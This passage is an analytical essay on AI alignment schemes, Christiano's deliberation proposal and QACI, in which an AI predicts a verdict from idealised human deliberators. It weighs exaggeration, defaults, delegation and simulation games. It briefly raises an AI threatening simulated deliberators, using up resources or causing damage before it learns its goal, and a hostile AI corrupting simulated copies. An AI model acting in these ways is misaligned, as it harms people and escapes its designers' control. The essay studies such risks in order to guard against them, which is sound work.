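Researchers can correct some biases by comparing predictions with real answers. Wang and colleagues asked models to predict how far Americans overestimate the other party's hostility towards them. Giving the models 500 people's answers to learn from reduced one model's average error from about 47 points to 3.5, although another model's stayed near 29. Nobody can make this comparison for a deliberation that never takes place. Designers could test the AI on short, real deliberations, but they would have to assume that it makes similar errors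 about long ones.

### Verdicts the AI cannot predict

Christiano assumed that an AI could come to share people's confidence that a careful deliberation would not favour torture. In the first discussion of his proposal, a commenter challenged this with a thought experiment about a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. In the thought experiment, the definition of the AI's goal contains only a hash of the brain scan, with an instruction to search through all possible files until one matches.

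If the hash is long enough, the definition still picks out the same scan and so the same verdict. People would still be confident that the verdict does not favour torture, because they know whose brain was scanned. But an AI that had only the definition could not conclude this without breaking the hash. So a definition can settle what the verdict is while giving the AI no practical way to learn anything about it. The commenter suspected that the full scan would be little better for an early AI, which would have to build a working model of a person from raw data.

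One reply is that the AI could imitate how people predict one another, or ask people directly. The commenter was not convinced, because the AI would already need a usable model of a person to imitate how people think about each other. It was also unclear to the commenter what the AI could ask, or how anyone could answer, when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

Language models have largely overcome this objection for simple facts about human values. They learn about people from what people have written, and they can discuss torture in ordinary words without a formal definition. In Peng and colleagues' tests, even the model given no information about the individual had an accuracy of 0.734, against 0.629 for random answers. The hash argument is still a problem for anything that depends on the details of one brain, or on how centuries of reflection would change it, because no written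 record covers these.

If the AI can learn nothing about some part of the verdict, the deliberators gain nothing by adjusting that part, because the AI will act on its prior expectation whatever they conclude. This could happen even if the AI's accuracy is above 0.505, which is high enough for evidential reasoners to choose care over haste. The AI might correctly predict that they would be careful without being able to predict what they would decide.

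The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different difficulty. If exact prediction takes too much computation, the AI must use an approximation, and it is hard to specify what makes an approximation valid without already having another way to specify goals. Two predicted instructions might differ only by the word "not", while two others might share no words but mean the same thing. Judging which approximation is closer requires knowing which differences matter, which the deliberation was supposed to determine.

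Christiano answered that he had never expected exact predictions. The AI could choose the action with the highest expected score given its uncertainty about the verdict, so it would not have to settle on one approximate verdict. A mistake about the verdict then matters only if it changes how good the AI's options look. This is a good account of what "approximate" should mean, but it relies heavily on the AI's probabilities, because nothing in the definition will make the AI hesitate if it is confident in a wrong prediction.

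### Exaggerating to cancel the pull

An AI that pulls its predictions towards the average seems to invite exaggeration. As an illustration, suppose the verdict is the percentage of land to leave wild. The AI knows that groups like this one settle on m = 40 on average, and that their verdicts vary around this with variance s². It also has evidence about this group's verdict v, with noise of variance n². Its best estimate gives the evidence a weight of w = s²/(s² + n²), so on average it acts on

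a = m + w(v − m)

Let s and n both be 20 points, which makes w = 0.5. If the deliberators judge that 60 per cent should stay wild and give that as their verdict, the AI leaves 50 per cent wild on average. If they say 80 per cent instead, it leaves 60 per cent wild on average, which is the share they judged right.

This works only if the AI does not expect it. If the AI learns that such groups always double their distance from 40, it will expect their verdicts to vary twice as widely. That makes s² four times as large and raises w to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A verdict of 80 then leads the AI to leave 72 per cent wild. This overshoots the group's sincere verdict of 60 by 12 points, whereas the AI fell short by 10 when the group reported that verdict sincerely.

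Some degree of exaggeration still comes out right when the AI expects it. If groups stretch their distance from 40 by a factor of k, the weight becomes k²/(k² + 1). The action then matches their judgement when

k × k²/(k² + 1) = 1, or k³ = k² + 1

This gives k ≈ 1.47, so the group that judges 60 best should give a verdict of about 69. The last column of the table shows the squared gap between the AI's action and the group's judgement, averaged over all the groups the AI might face.

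| What the groups do | AI's weight w | Average action if they judge 60 best | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give sincere verdicts | 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| Double, and the AI does not expect it | 0.5 | 60 | 100 |
| Double, and the AI expects it | 0.8 | 72 | 400 |
| Stretch 1.47 times, and the AI expects it | 0.68 | 60 | 186 |

The deliberators can rely least on the row that looks best. People who exaggerate to change a prediction must believe that the AI can foresee what they will say, and if it can, it can probably also foresee that they will exaggerate. Causal reasoners who think the AI has already acted have no reason to exaggerate.

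Stretching 1.47 times reduces the average squared error only from 200 to 186, and even this small gain depends on where the noise comes from. The table is calculated for noise that stays the same size however much people exaggerate, as it would if the AI were reading a blurred copy of the verdict. But an AI that predicts people is more likely to be unsure what they would judge best. If it mistakes a judgement of 60 for one of 65, and knows that the group doubles, it will expect a verdict of 90 instead of 80. Doubling then corrects the average action to 60 but also doubles the noise in it, so the average squared error is 400. With this kind of noise, no amount of exaggeration does better than a sincere verdict.

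The group wants 60 per cent left wild, but the AI leaves only 50 because it does not know this. Among all the groups for which its evidence points to 60, the average judgement is 50, because evidence that far from 40 is usually partly noise. So 50 is the AI's best guess, and deliberators who had not yet reached a conclusion would want it to act on that guess.

To exaggerate by the right amount, the deliberators would also have to know w and m. If the AI improves until w is 0.9, a sincere verdict of 60 leads it to leave 58 per cent of the land wild, while a verdict of 80 leads it to leave 76 per cent. So as the AI improves, sincere verdicts get better results, while exaggerating as much as a poor predictor required gets worse ones. If the AI expected 70 rather than 40, then with w = 0.5 a sincere verdict would lead to 65 and a verdict of 80 to 75, so exaggerating upwards would push the action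 further from what they wanted. Verdicts also cannot go above 100 per cent. Groups that double their distance from an expected 40 would have to say 100 for every judgement of 70 or above, and the AI could not tell these judgements apart.

### Signal jamming

Economists call it signal jamming when people interfere with a signal to influence what others infer from it. In the economist Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers set future wages by estimating the manager's talent from past output. A manager can look more talented by working harder. Employers know this, so they subtract the effort they expect. The effort then doesn't mislead them, but the manager still has to make it, because employers who expected it would mistake lower output for lower talent. Koch et al. (2009) tested this mechanism in a laboratory and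 report prima facie evidence for it in *Career concerns incentives*.

Whether the deliberators could be trapped in the same way depends on what the AI has to follow. If its goal is their verdict, it should not correct for exaggeration, since an exaggerated verdict is still the verdict. But if its goal is what they really judge best, it will halve the verdict's distance from 40 for any group it expects to double that distance. It would then take an honest 60 to mean 50, even with no noise. Everyone would have to exaggerate to be understood, as teachers do in references when "good" has come to mean mediocre.

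The manager always wants to look more talented, and so works harder when employers give output more weight, but deliberators who want the AI's action to match their judgement exaggerate more when the AI gives their verdict less weight.

This affects how the AI's designers should handle exaggeration. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a decision-maker who knows that people are manipulating the data. The decision-maker could keep re-estimating how much weight the data deserve until the weight fits the behaviour it produces. In the paper's illustration, the weight starts at 1 and settles at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker does better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6, even if the resulting data would justify 0.75. People manipulate less when they gain less from it, so the data become more informative.

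That advice would backfire with deliberators who exaggerate to overcome the pull towards the average, because a lower weight would give them a reason to exaggerate more. It would suit a group divided between a faction that always wants more wilderness and one that always wants more cities, because each faction has more reason to inflate its demands if the AI responds strongly to them.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, manipulation destroys information when people differ in how much they manipulate and the observer does not know by how much. A verdict of 80 could then come from a group that strongly favours wilderness or from one that favours it less but exaggerates a lot. If everyone exaggerates by doubling, an observer who knows this can halve the verdict to recover the original.

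### Guarding against disaster

The deliberators may worry less about a prediction that is ten points off than about a rare error with disastrous consequences. Unlike exaggerating the verdict, protecting against such an error still works when the AI expects it.

One safeguard against prediction error is to score plans on a bounded scale. Suppose the AI is 95 per cent sure that the verdict gives a gentle plan 0.9 and a reckless plan 0, but sees a 5 per cent chance that it gives the gentle plan 0 and the reckless plan 100. The reckless plan then has an expected score of 5, against 0.855 for the gentle one, so the AI chooses the reckless plan because of an unlikely reading of the verdict. If scores cannot exceed 1, the reckless plan's expected score falls to 0.05, and the AI chooses the gentle plan.

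Suppose that in 5 per cent of the AI's hypotheses, something hostile has corrupted the answer. If the AI averages over all its hypotheses, the hostile ones influence whatever it does. A participant in a discussion of QACI proposed that the AI instead pick one hypothesis at random, according to its probabilities, and follow only that one. This would give a 95 per cent chance of an uncorrupted goal, but a 5 per cent chance that the AI wholeheartedly pursues a hostile one. Averaging seems safer if scores are bounded, because the hostile hypotheses can then change the AI's choice only between plans that the others score similarly.

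Redundancy protects against accidents during the deliberation. In QACI, one user's notes become the next user's question, perhaps millions of times. A critic pointed out that somewhere in a chain that long, the user will step outside and be hit by a truck, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and save gibberish that the AI then interprets as mathematics. Leake proposes putting a thousand slight variations of each question to a thousand copies of the user. A program would discard missing or garbled answers, combine the rest and pass them on. The process would depend on a small number of users only at the very start.

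If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, about one answer in each round will be bad, and the others will outweigh it. But the copies are the same person answering nearly the same question, so they may all make the same mistake, and having more copies does not protect against that. Leake concedes that a strange and infectious idea could spread through the whole network, and that a hostile AI built inside one of the simulated worlds could probably corrupt every copy at once. Leake thinks the spread of such an idea is unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising, but can only hope that the hostile AI never arises.

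The deliberators could also include a cautious default in their verdict, such as keeping options open and consulting living people. QACI allows for this, because its users do not have to describe an ideal world. Leake notes that they could give high scores to actions leading to an assistant that accepts correction and helps people devise a better scheme. The AI might well predict a default correctly even when it cannot predict the details of a grand plan, because many different groups would include something similar.

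If the deliberators score the outcomes honestly, including the ones they fear, they do not also have to tell the AI how sure it must be before it abandons the default. Suppose the grand plan is worth 100 if the AI has understood it and −100 if it has not, while the default is worth 50 either way. An AI that maximises the expected score will then carry out the plan only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that it has understood it.

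### Giving the AI less to decide

A default limits what the AI does when it is unsure. The deliberators could go further and give it authority over only some kinds of decision, even when it is sure. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show that handing every possible decision to an agent whose beliefs and values differ from your own is reasonable only under a very strict condition. The agent must prefer one act to another whenever you would prefer it after learning what the agent believes and wants.

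An AI that mispredicts a verdict is much like an agent with slightly wrong values, so it is unlikely to meet this condition for every decision. Handing over a narrower set of decisions requires far less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, you think rain is as likely as not and must accept or refuse a bet on it. An adviser says 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. If you knew this, you would never agree with the adviser's odds, and you would sometimes want to take bets that the adviser refuses. But you should still let the adviser decide, because the adviser's choice is never worse than the one you would make alone and is sometimes better. An AI whose predictions lean too far towards the average is like this adviser, because its predictions are too cautious but still on the correct side of the average.

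The harm from misaligned values can also outweigh the benefit of better information. In another example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Before choosing for her, Bob can rule out one of the two amounts that the box does not contain. If he shared her values, he would get her 2.33 on average. But he overvalues the contents by 4 half the time and undervalues them by 3 the other half, so he gets her only 1.92. Alice should therefore choose for herself.

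Alice might still delegate if Bob had access to boxes that she does not. Herrmann and colleagues describe a second set of boxes, with three available to both Alice and Bob and two good ones available only to Bob. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 by herself and 1.90 through Bob, so she should delegate even if he charges her 1.

The deliberators could let the AI act freely in areas where it can do much that people cannot and a misprediction would do little harm, such as curing diseases. They could reserve other decisions, such as who should govern, for living people. But the AI must then also predict where the boundary lies, and borderline cases, such as a cure that requires changing human nature, are easy to misjudge.

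### Who should hedge

The deliberators, the AI and its designers can all guard against misprediction, but if they do so independently, they can overcorrect. On Arbital, Christiano says that an AI that is uncertain what people would conclude after reflection will "behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty". If so, deliberators who lower their scores to allow for misprediction are correcting for uncertainty that the AI has already taken into account.

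For example, suppose a bold plan is worth 100 if the AI has understood it and nothing otherwise, and a safe plan is worth 85. The AI is 90 per cent sure that it has understood, so the bold plan has an expected value of 90 and is the better choice. If the deliberators also take off 10 per cent for the same risk, they will score the bold plan at 90. The AI then multiplies this by 0.9, gets 81, and chooses the safe plan. Either discount alone would be reasonable, but applying both leads the AI to choose a plan whose expected value is 5 lower.

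The AI's caution protects people only if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time. The bold plan is then worth only 70, but the AI still chooses it over the safe plan. The deliberators could prevent this by scoring the bold plan lower, if they knew that the AI was overconfident. A QACI user has no way to find out. Christiano's deliberators could simulate the AI and check, although that would expose them to its threats. The designers are better placed, because they can compare the AI's predictions with what real people conclude in shorter deliberations and lower the AI's confidence if necessary.

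The designers also have to consider what the AI will do while it is still working out the verdict. Leake hopes it will reason that the user would probably dislike it causing damage, whatever goal they choose. But readers of Christiano's proposal worried that an AI might use up the universe's resources calculating the verdict. A commenter on QACI feared instead that an AI unable to tell which outcomes score well would do nothing forever. The deliberators can do little about either problem, since the AI might do the damage before it has learned enough about their verdict to be guided by it. The designers therefore have to limit the AI's resources and powers during this period.

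The deliberators should still account for their own doubts about what is good, since these are part of a sincere verdict. The AI's uncertainty about the verdict does not cover these doubts, because even a perfect prediction would only reveal what the deliberators had concluded. If they end up 60 per cent confident that wilderness matters more than cities, their scores should reflect that. The AI can then add its own doubt about whether it has understood them without counting anything twice.

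## Making the reasoning easy to predict

The deliberators could try to make the AI's errors rarer by being easy to predict, instead of correcting for those errors. This can mean that their verdict is easy to guess, their reasoning is easy to follow, or they reach a conclusion early enough for a weak predictor to see it.

A verdict is easy to guess if nearly every thoughtful group would give it, such as the cautious default of keeping options open. An AI could predict such a verdict even if it couldn't understand any of the discussion.

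Reasoning is easy to follow if the deliberators write down their premises and explain each step. The AI can then reconstruct the discussion, but it may still fail to predict the conclusion, just as a proof can surprise the people who check it. If a group argued clearly and then decided by tossing a coin, the AI could follow the arguments but couldn't reliably predict the verdict.

Timing matters when the AI can model only the start of the deliberation. If the deliberators resolve on their first day to take care and then think for centuries, the AI may predict that resolution without knowing any of their later conclusions.

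Causal reasoners who are sure that the AI has already acted have no reason to make their reasoning easy to predict. Predictability matters to evidential and updateless reasoners, to deliberators who might be simulations run to make the prediction, and to the designers who choose the deliberators.

### Deciding early enough for a weaker predictor

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which having more computing power seems to hurt you. You have much more of it than the predictor, so you can simulate the predictor and learn whether it filled the opaque box. Once you know, you see no reason to leave behind the $1,000 in the other box. The predictor cannot simulate you in full, but it can work out that someone in your position would take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If you had been unable to simulate it, you might have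 taken only the opaque box and found $1 million inside.

Christiano's deliberators are in this position because no physical AI could match their unlimited computer. Finnveden (2019) warned in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that knowing the right answer to toy problems like Newcomb's is only a beginning, and commenters discussed Newcomb's problem at length.

The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that deliberation takes time. If an agent calculates the whole time and decides only at the end, a slower predictor has no earlier decision to detect. Demski imagined a predictor that works like a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet proved. Such a predictor could pick up the early parts of the agent's reasoning even if it ran much more slowly than the agent. The agent could therefore commit to taking one box during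 that early reasoning, then go on thinking about everything else.

The agent would have to know, before it had thought for long, that deciding early was a good idea. Demski suggested that it could first practise on smaller problems of the same kind, and might notice that deciding early leads to better results in some of them. If it noticed too late, it would probably do best to take both boxes.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different solution for a game played over many rounds. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. The simulation works if the agent avoids programs that need more computing power than the predictor has. The agent can learn from experience that if it avoids those programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Deliberators who give one verdict and never learn the outcome would have to reach this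 rule by argument instead.

Kosoy was not convinced that people should want to do well against very weak predictors. Kosoy's half-serious example was a one-line "predictor" that always defects, with a code comment that it does so only because it knows you will. Cooperating with it would be pointless. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough. An early decision helps only if the AI can detect it and would have acted differently without it.

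Deciding early also means deciding with little knowledge. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed that an agent think briefly, then choose a policy that determines how it will use the results of longer thought. This handles several problems that seem to need updateless reasoning, but the agent still has to decide how long to think first, so the trade-off Soto described between learning and commitment remains. In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy suggested that commitments should expire after a finite time, so that a foolish early one would not do permanent harm.

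The deliberators can reduce this risk by committing early to taking care, while leaving the content of the verdict open. They could also agree on the first day that the AI should not endanger anyone while it is working out what they want. A weak AI is more likely to predict these early decisions correctly than anything the deliberators conclude centuries later, so it could act reasonably well long before it could model the whole deliberation.

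### Arguments instead of nested simulations

Prediction becomes harder if the deliberators also predict the AI. An AI that simulates them has to simulate their simulation of it, which contains another simulation of them, and so on without end.

One remedy is to end the chain of simulations at random. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma who watch a simulation of themselves before they choose. The simulated pair also watch a simulation before choosing, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that no further simulation runs and the pair must choose without watching one. On average, there are 99 simulated pairs for every real one.

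A single simulation would not help, because anyone who had watched it would know that they were real and could safely betray the other player. With nested simulations, players who have watched one may still be simulated themselves, and the pair watching them would then see any betrayal. Both players can therefore cooperate as long as they have seen only cooperation. However, this also makes extortion possible. For example, one player could insist on being allowed to betray the other whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

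Running a hundred long deliberations to predict one would take a lot of computation. The mathematician Andrew Critch argues that written arguments are a much more efficient way for two parties to agree without communicating, because an argument about someone who is reasoning about you can be finite. Critch's simplest example is a short result in logic called Payor's Lemma.

Let x be the statement "the deliberators take care and the AI helps", and write □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose each side follows the rule "do my part if I can prove that a proof of x would make x true". If both sides can find the proof, they both do their part, so

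□(□x → x) → x

It follows that both do their part:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" holds trivially. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore also prove □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
2. Combining this with the rule gives □x → x.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) is true.
4. By the rule, x is true.

Neither side simulates the other. But each has to know that the other follows the rule, and nobody can prove this about people, because their reasoning does not follow a formal system. Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something similar informally when they ask which norms others asking the same question would endorse.

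An AI could use an informal argument of this kind to predict the deliberators' verdict without simulating them, if their reasoning were orderly enough for a short argument to capture.

### Games in which one player can simulate another

Being predictable can also make others willing to trust you. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what another will do. Their main example is a trust game, which a later paper repeats with simpler payoffs. A borrower asks a lender for $100,000 and sends a robot to handle the deal. In the table, the lender's payoff comes first, in thousands of dollars:

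| | The robot cooperates | The robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| The lender trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| The lender walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, a lender who trusts the robot can expect it to take the money. The lender therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose the lender can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn its exact action. The borrower will not always send an honest robot, because the lender would then save the fee and trust it blindly, which would tempt the borrower to cheat. Let d be the chance that the robot betrays. The lender's two options are then worth:

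trusting blindly: 20 − 120d

simulating first: 20(1 − d) − 2

These are equal when d is 0.02. The borrower has no preference between honest and dishonest robots when the lender simulates 80 per cent of the time, because betrayal then earns 0.2 × 100 = 20, the same as cooperation. In this equilibrium the lender averages 17.6 and the borrower 20, so both gain from simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that cheap enough simulation makes such an improvement possible whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. The equilibrium in which the lender walks out still exists.

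The result depends on learning the exact action. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, let the robot use random numbers that the lender cannot foresee, so that simulation reveals only how likely it is to cooperate. Call this probability p. A lender who has already paid the fee will trust the robot as long as

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 100/120 ≈ 83.3%

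The borrower has no reason to send a robot that is more honest than this. But then the lender only breaks even on the loan and loses the fee, so simulating is no longer worthwhile and both players end up with nothing again.

The gain returns if the lender can trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Suppose partial trust earns each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and moves 25 from the lender to the borrower if it betrays. The lender will then trust the robot fully only if

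20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p), or p ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88.2%

At 88.2 per cent, the borrower averages about 29 with full trust and about 12 with partial trust, so the borrower gains by being honest enough to keep full trust. In one equilibrium with a fee of 2, the borrower sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and otherwise sends one that always betrays. The lender simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, the lender makes about 3.4 and the borrower about 17.2.

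Some of this carries over if we treat the AI as the lender and the deliberators as the robot. The AI acts on what it learns, and learning more takes computing power. The deliberators may be unable to tell whether they are being simulated, which the 2023 paper also assumes about the robot. A cautious default resembles partial trust, since it gives the AI something modest to do when it has only a rough idea of how the deliberators will behave. Deliberators who were careful only most of the time would be like the 83.3 per cent robot, so if they want the AI's full help, they should be careful every time.

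Other assumptions do not hold for the deliberators. A dishonest borrower robs the lender, but hasty deliberators gain only their local stake and take nothing from the AI. The borrower also chooses a robot before the lender looks at it, so even causal reasoning can favour an honest one. Deliberators who start thinking after the brain scan cannot make that kind of advance choice, so the results apply more directly to the designers who choose the deliberators. Both papers also assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that only one side can simulate the other, but Christiano's deliberators can simulate the AI in return.

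This last difference matters a great deal. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, and always picks a response for which no alternative would be better for both players. They prove that learning only probabilities never makes both players better off in such games. Deliberators who see what the AI does before giving their verdict are in a similar position. A QACI user cannot see what the AI does, and so is more like the robot that does not know how far the lender trusts it.

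### Teaching the predictor

People who know that a machine is learning from them can choose their actions partly to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A *literal* person only pursues a goal, while a *pedagogic* person also tries to show the robot what the goal is. Robots get the same labels according to which kind of person they assume they are learning from.

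Suppose a robot wants to know whether people may walk on the grass, and initially thinks both answers equally likely. If the grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes two-thirds confident that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain, but it may be wrong if the person was just going for a walk.

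Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one in any game where person and robot share the same payoff. Write U for the payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the corresponding robots. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because people teach the literal robot only in ways that do at least as well as acting literally. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. Treating literal behaviour as teaching therefore never does better than treating it as literal, and can do worse.

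They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Half the instructions asked people only to score points, and the other half said that a learner would watch and then play a similar game. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of those asked to teach.

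A more accurate model of people might not solve this. In Milli and Dragan's constructed example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the goals behind it a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). This matters more if the AI has to infer what the deliberators judge best from what they write than if it only has to predict their verdict.

Later work makes a better case for teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place. The person will add one more, and then the robot will add another. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

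Suppose a robot initially assigns probability b to the first shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone building the second shape would have done this half the time, so a literal robot raises that probability only to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot will build the second shape whatever the person does. A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear with no extra effort by starting on top. It takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape, so the person can get either shape built.

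With b at 0.2, the robot builds the right shape this often:

| | The person is literal | The person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pedagogic robot | 60% | 100% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They also argue that this reasoning makes the robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. The table supports this, since the literal robot never builds the first shape. But a pedagogic robot still builds the wrong shape half the time for a literal person who wants the second one, the mismatch Milli and Dragan warned about. The 2026 paper tests its method on simulated players, so it does not show how often real people would send the right signals.

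The deliberators face the same risk if they write for the AI's benefit. An AI that expects a lesson might read a passing remark about wilderness as a hint, and one that expects plain reasoning might miss a hint the deliberators planted. They can't check which the AI expects unless they can simulate it. The designers could settle this beforehand by telling both the deliberators and the AI that the deliberators will write plainly. This would be easy in QACI, where the user and the AI are both already told the plan.

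### What predictability costs

A predictable player is easier to exploit. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the player being simulated. In other games, it can hurt both players. In one of their examples, two people can start a successful business, and one of them would then put the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the first person refuses to start the business. If simulation revealed only probabilities, a random password would protect the account and the business could go ahead. The deliberators might similarly need to keep some choices unpredictable, such as whether to give in to a particular threat.

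Deliberators who try to be predictable may also favour simple answers over right ones. Suppose a subtle verdict is worth 100 if the AI predicts it correctly, a simple one is worth 80, and a misprediction is worth nothing. If the AI predicts the subtle verdict correctly 60 per cent of the time and the simple one 90 per cent of the time, the simple one has the higher expected value, 72 against 60. If its accuracy rises to 95 and 99 per cent, the subtle one has the higher expected value, 95 against about 79. Deliberators who do not know how accurate the AI is could return the subtle verdict along with a simple default for the AI to use if it is unsure. But if they followed Kosoy's rule and avoided every calculation too demanding for the AI to copy, they might never find the subtle verdict, and their unlimited computer would be of little use.

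A deliberation is also worth having only if it can change people's minds. In a society that took slavery for granted, the easiest verdict to predict would have been that slavery was acceptable. An AI that could guess the verdict from the deliberators' opening views would have learned little from their reflection. Deliberators therefore need to be free to follow an argument to a conclusion that neither they nor the AI expected.

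Deliberators can explore ideas freely, but they could mislead themselves if they tested whether care matters by being hasty at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in an agent that learns by occasionally acting at random. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot foresee the random betrayals, so the agent benefits from them, concludes that betrayal works, and betrays more often. The opponent learns to expect this and betrays too, but the agent still sees no connection between its own choice and the opponent's.

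### When the deliberators see the prediction

Deliberators who see a prediction of their verdict can make it fail if they want to, however orderly their reasoning. The philosopher Amanda Askell gives an example in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* A machine predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. Bob, a new test subject, does the opposite of whatever people say he will probably do. The machine is just as accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask the machine what he will do if they show him its prediction.

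Askell's argument shows that three things cannot all be true: a machine always predicts Bob's behaviour correctly, it tells Bob its prediction, and Bob always does the opposite of what he is told he will do. The argument does not depend on Bob acting randomly or on the machine lacking information about him. Askell concludes that some behaviour may be impossible to predict in such cases, but does not find this very worrying, because the prediction itself affects the behaviour being predicted.

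Kosoy made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), and added that an agent also cannot fully predict itself. The hypotheses it considers have to be simpler than it is, so none of them can describe it completely. The deliberators therefore cannot be sure they are predictable just by checking what they expect to conclude.

Bob's rule resembles the policy of being hasty only if the AI has helped, which was the worst of the four policies available to updateless deliberators. Few groups would adopt it on purpose, but people who dislike a machine telling them what they will conclude might gradually come to follow it. This could happen to Christiano's deliberators, but not to a QACI user, who never sees the prediction.

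A prediction can still come true after the deliberators see it. Suppose the verdict is the percentage of land to leave wild, and the deliberators would answer 80 − v̂/3 if shown a prediction of v̂. Higher predictions lower their answer, but a prediction of 60 still comes true, since 80 − 20 = 60. An AI that understood how they react could find this number. No such prediction exists for Bob, because he jumps from one option to the other.

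## Whether strategy corrupts what the deliberators sincerely value

Deliberators may stretch a verdict, simplify it or stick to it under threat, because of how they expect the AI to respond. Whether this damages the judgement that the designers hoped to learn depends on what the strategy changes. The deliberators' values, their judgement of what the AI should do and the verdict they output are separate, and strategy can change the verdict without changing the other two.

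Suppose a group values wild places for their own sake. After weighing this against people's need for farms and houses, it judges that the AI should leave 60 per cent of the land wild. It then gives a verdict of 70 per cent, because it expects the AI to leave less than the group asks for. If the group learned that the AI would follow its verdict exactly, it would go back to 60 without changing its judgment about the land or how it values wild places.

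The worry is that strategy will spread from the output to the judgement, and from there to the values. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI's likely response to a verdict gives the deliberators a reason to state that verdict.
2. People who state and defend a verdict come to believe it.
3. Over a long deliberation the change builds up, because each round of argument starts from beliefs that the last round has already shifted.
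4. The AI cannot tell the result from sincere judgement, so it does nothing to correct it.

If every step holds, the AI will faithfully serve values that the deliberators picked up while trying to manage it.

### Wanting to believe a verdict

If the AI's response also gave the deliberators a reason to believe a verdict, strategy would corrupt their judgement directly, without years of argument. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) illustrates this kind of reason with a demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. His threat gives you a strong reason to admire him but doesn't make him any more admirable.

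The case is a problem for the theory that a thing is valuable if there are reasons to favour it. Defenders of the theory have to explain why the demon's threat is the wrong kind of reason. One proposal is that the right reasons come from facts about the object, and the wrong ones from facts about the attitude, such as its usefulness. But when the demon demands to be favoured himself, he is the object, and his readiness to punish people is a fact about him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen try several other solutions and end up unsure whether the problem can be solved.

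Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gives a different account, on which a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he is guilty, while the mob's threat bears only on whether it would be good to believe he is. You can be completely convinced that the belief would be useful and still not hold it, because you haven't settled whether he is guilty.

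Stating a verdict is different, because it is an action. Hieronymi holds that the distinction does not arise for ordinary actions such as turning left or making dinner, since whatever counts in favour of the action bears on whether to do it. The deliberators' three questions therefore come apart:

| | Question to settle | Does the AI's response to the verdict bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| What they value | What is good for its own sake? | No |
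| What they judge | What should the AI do? | Only as evidence of what the AI can do well |
| What they output | What shall we state? | Yes |

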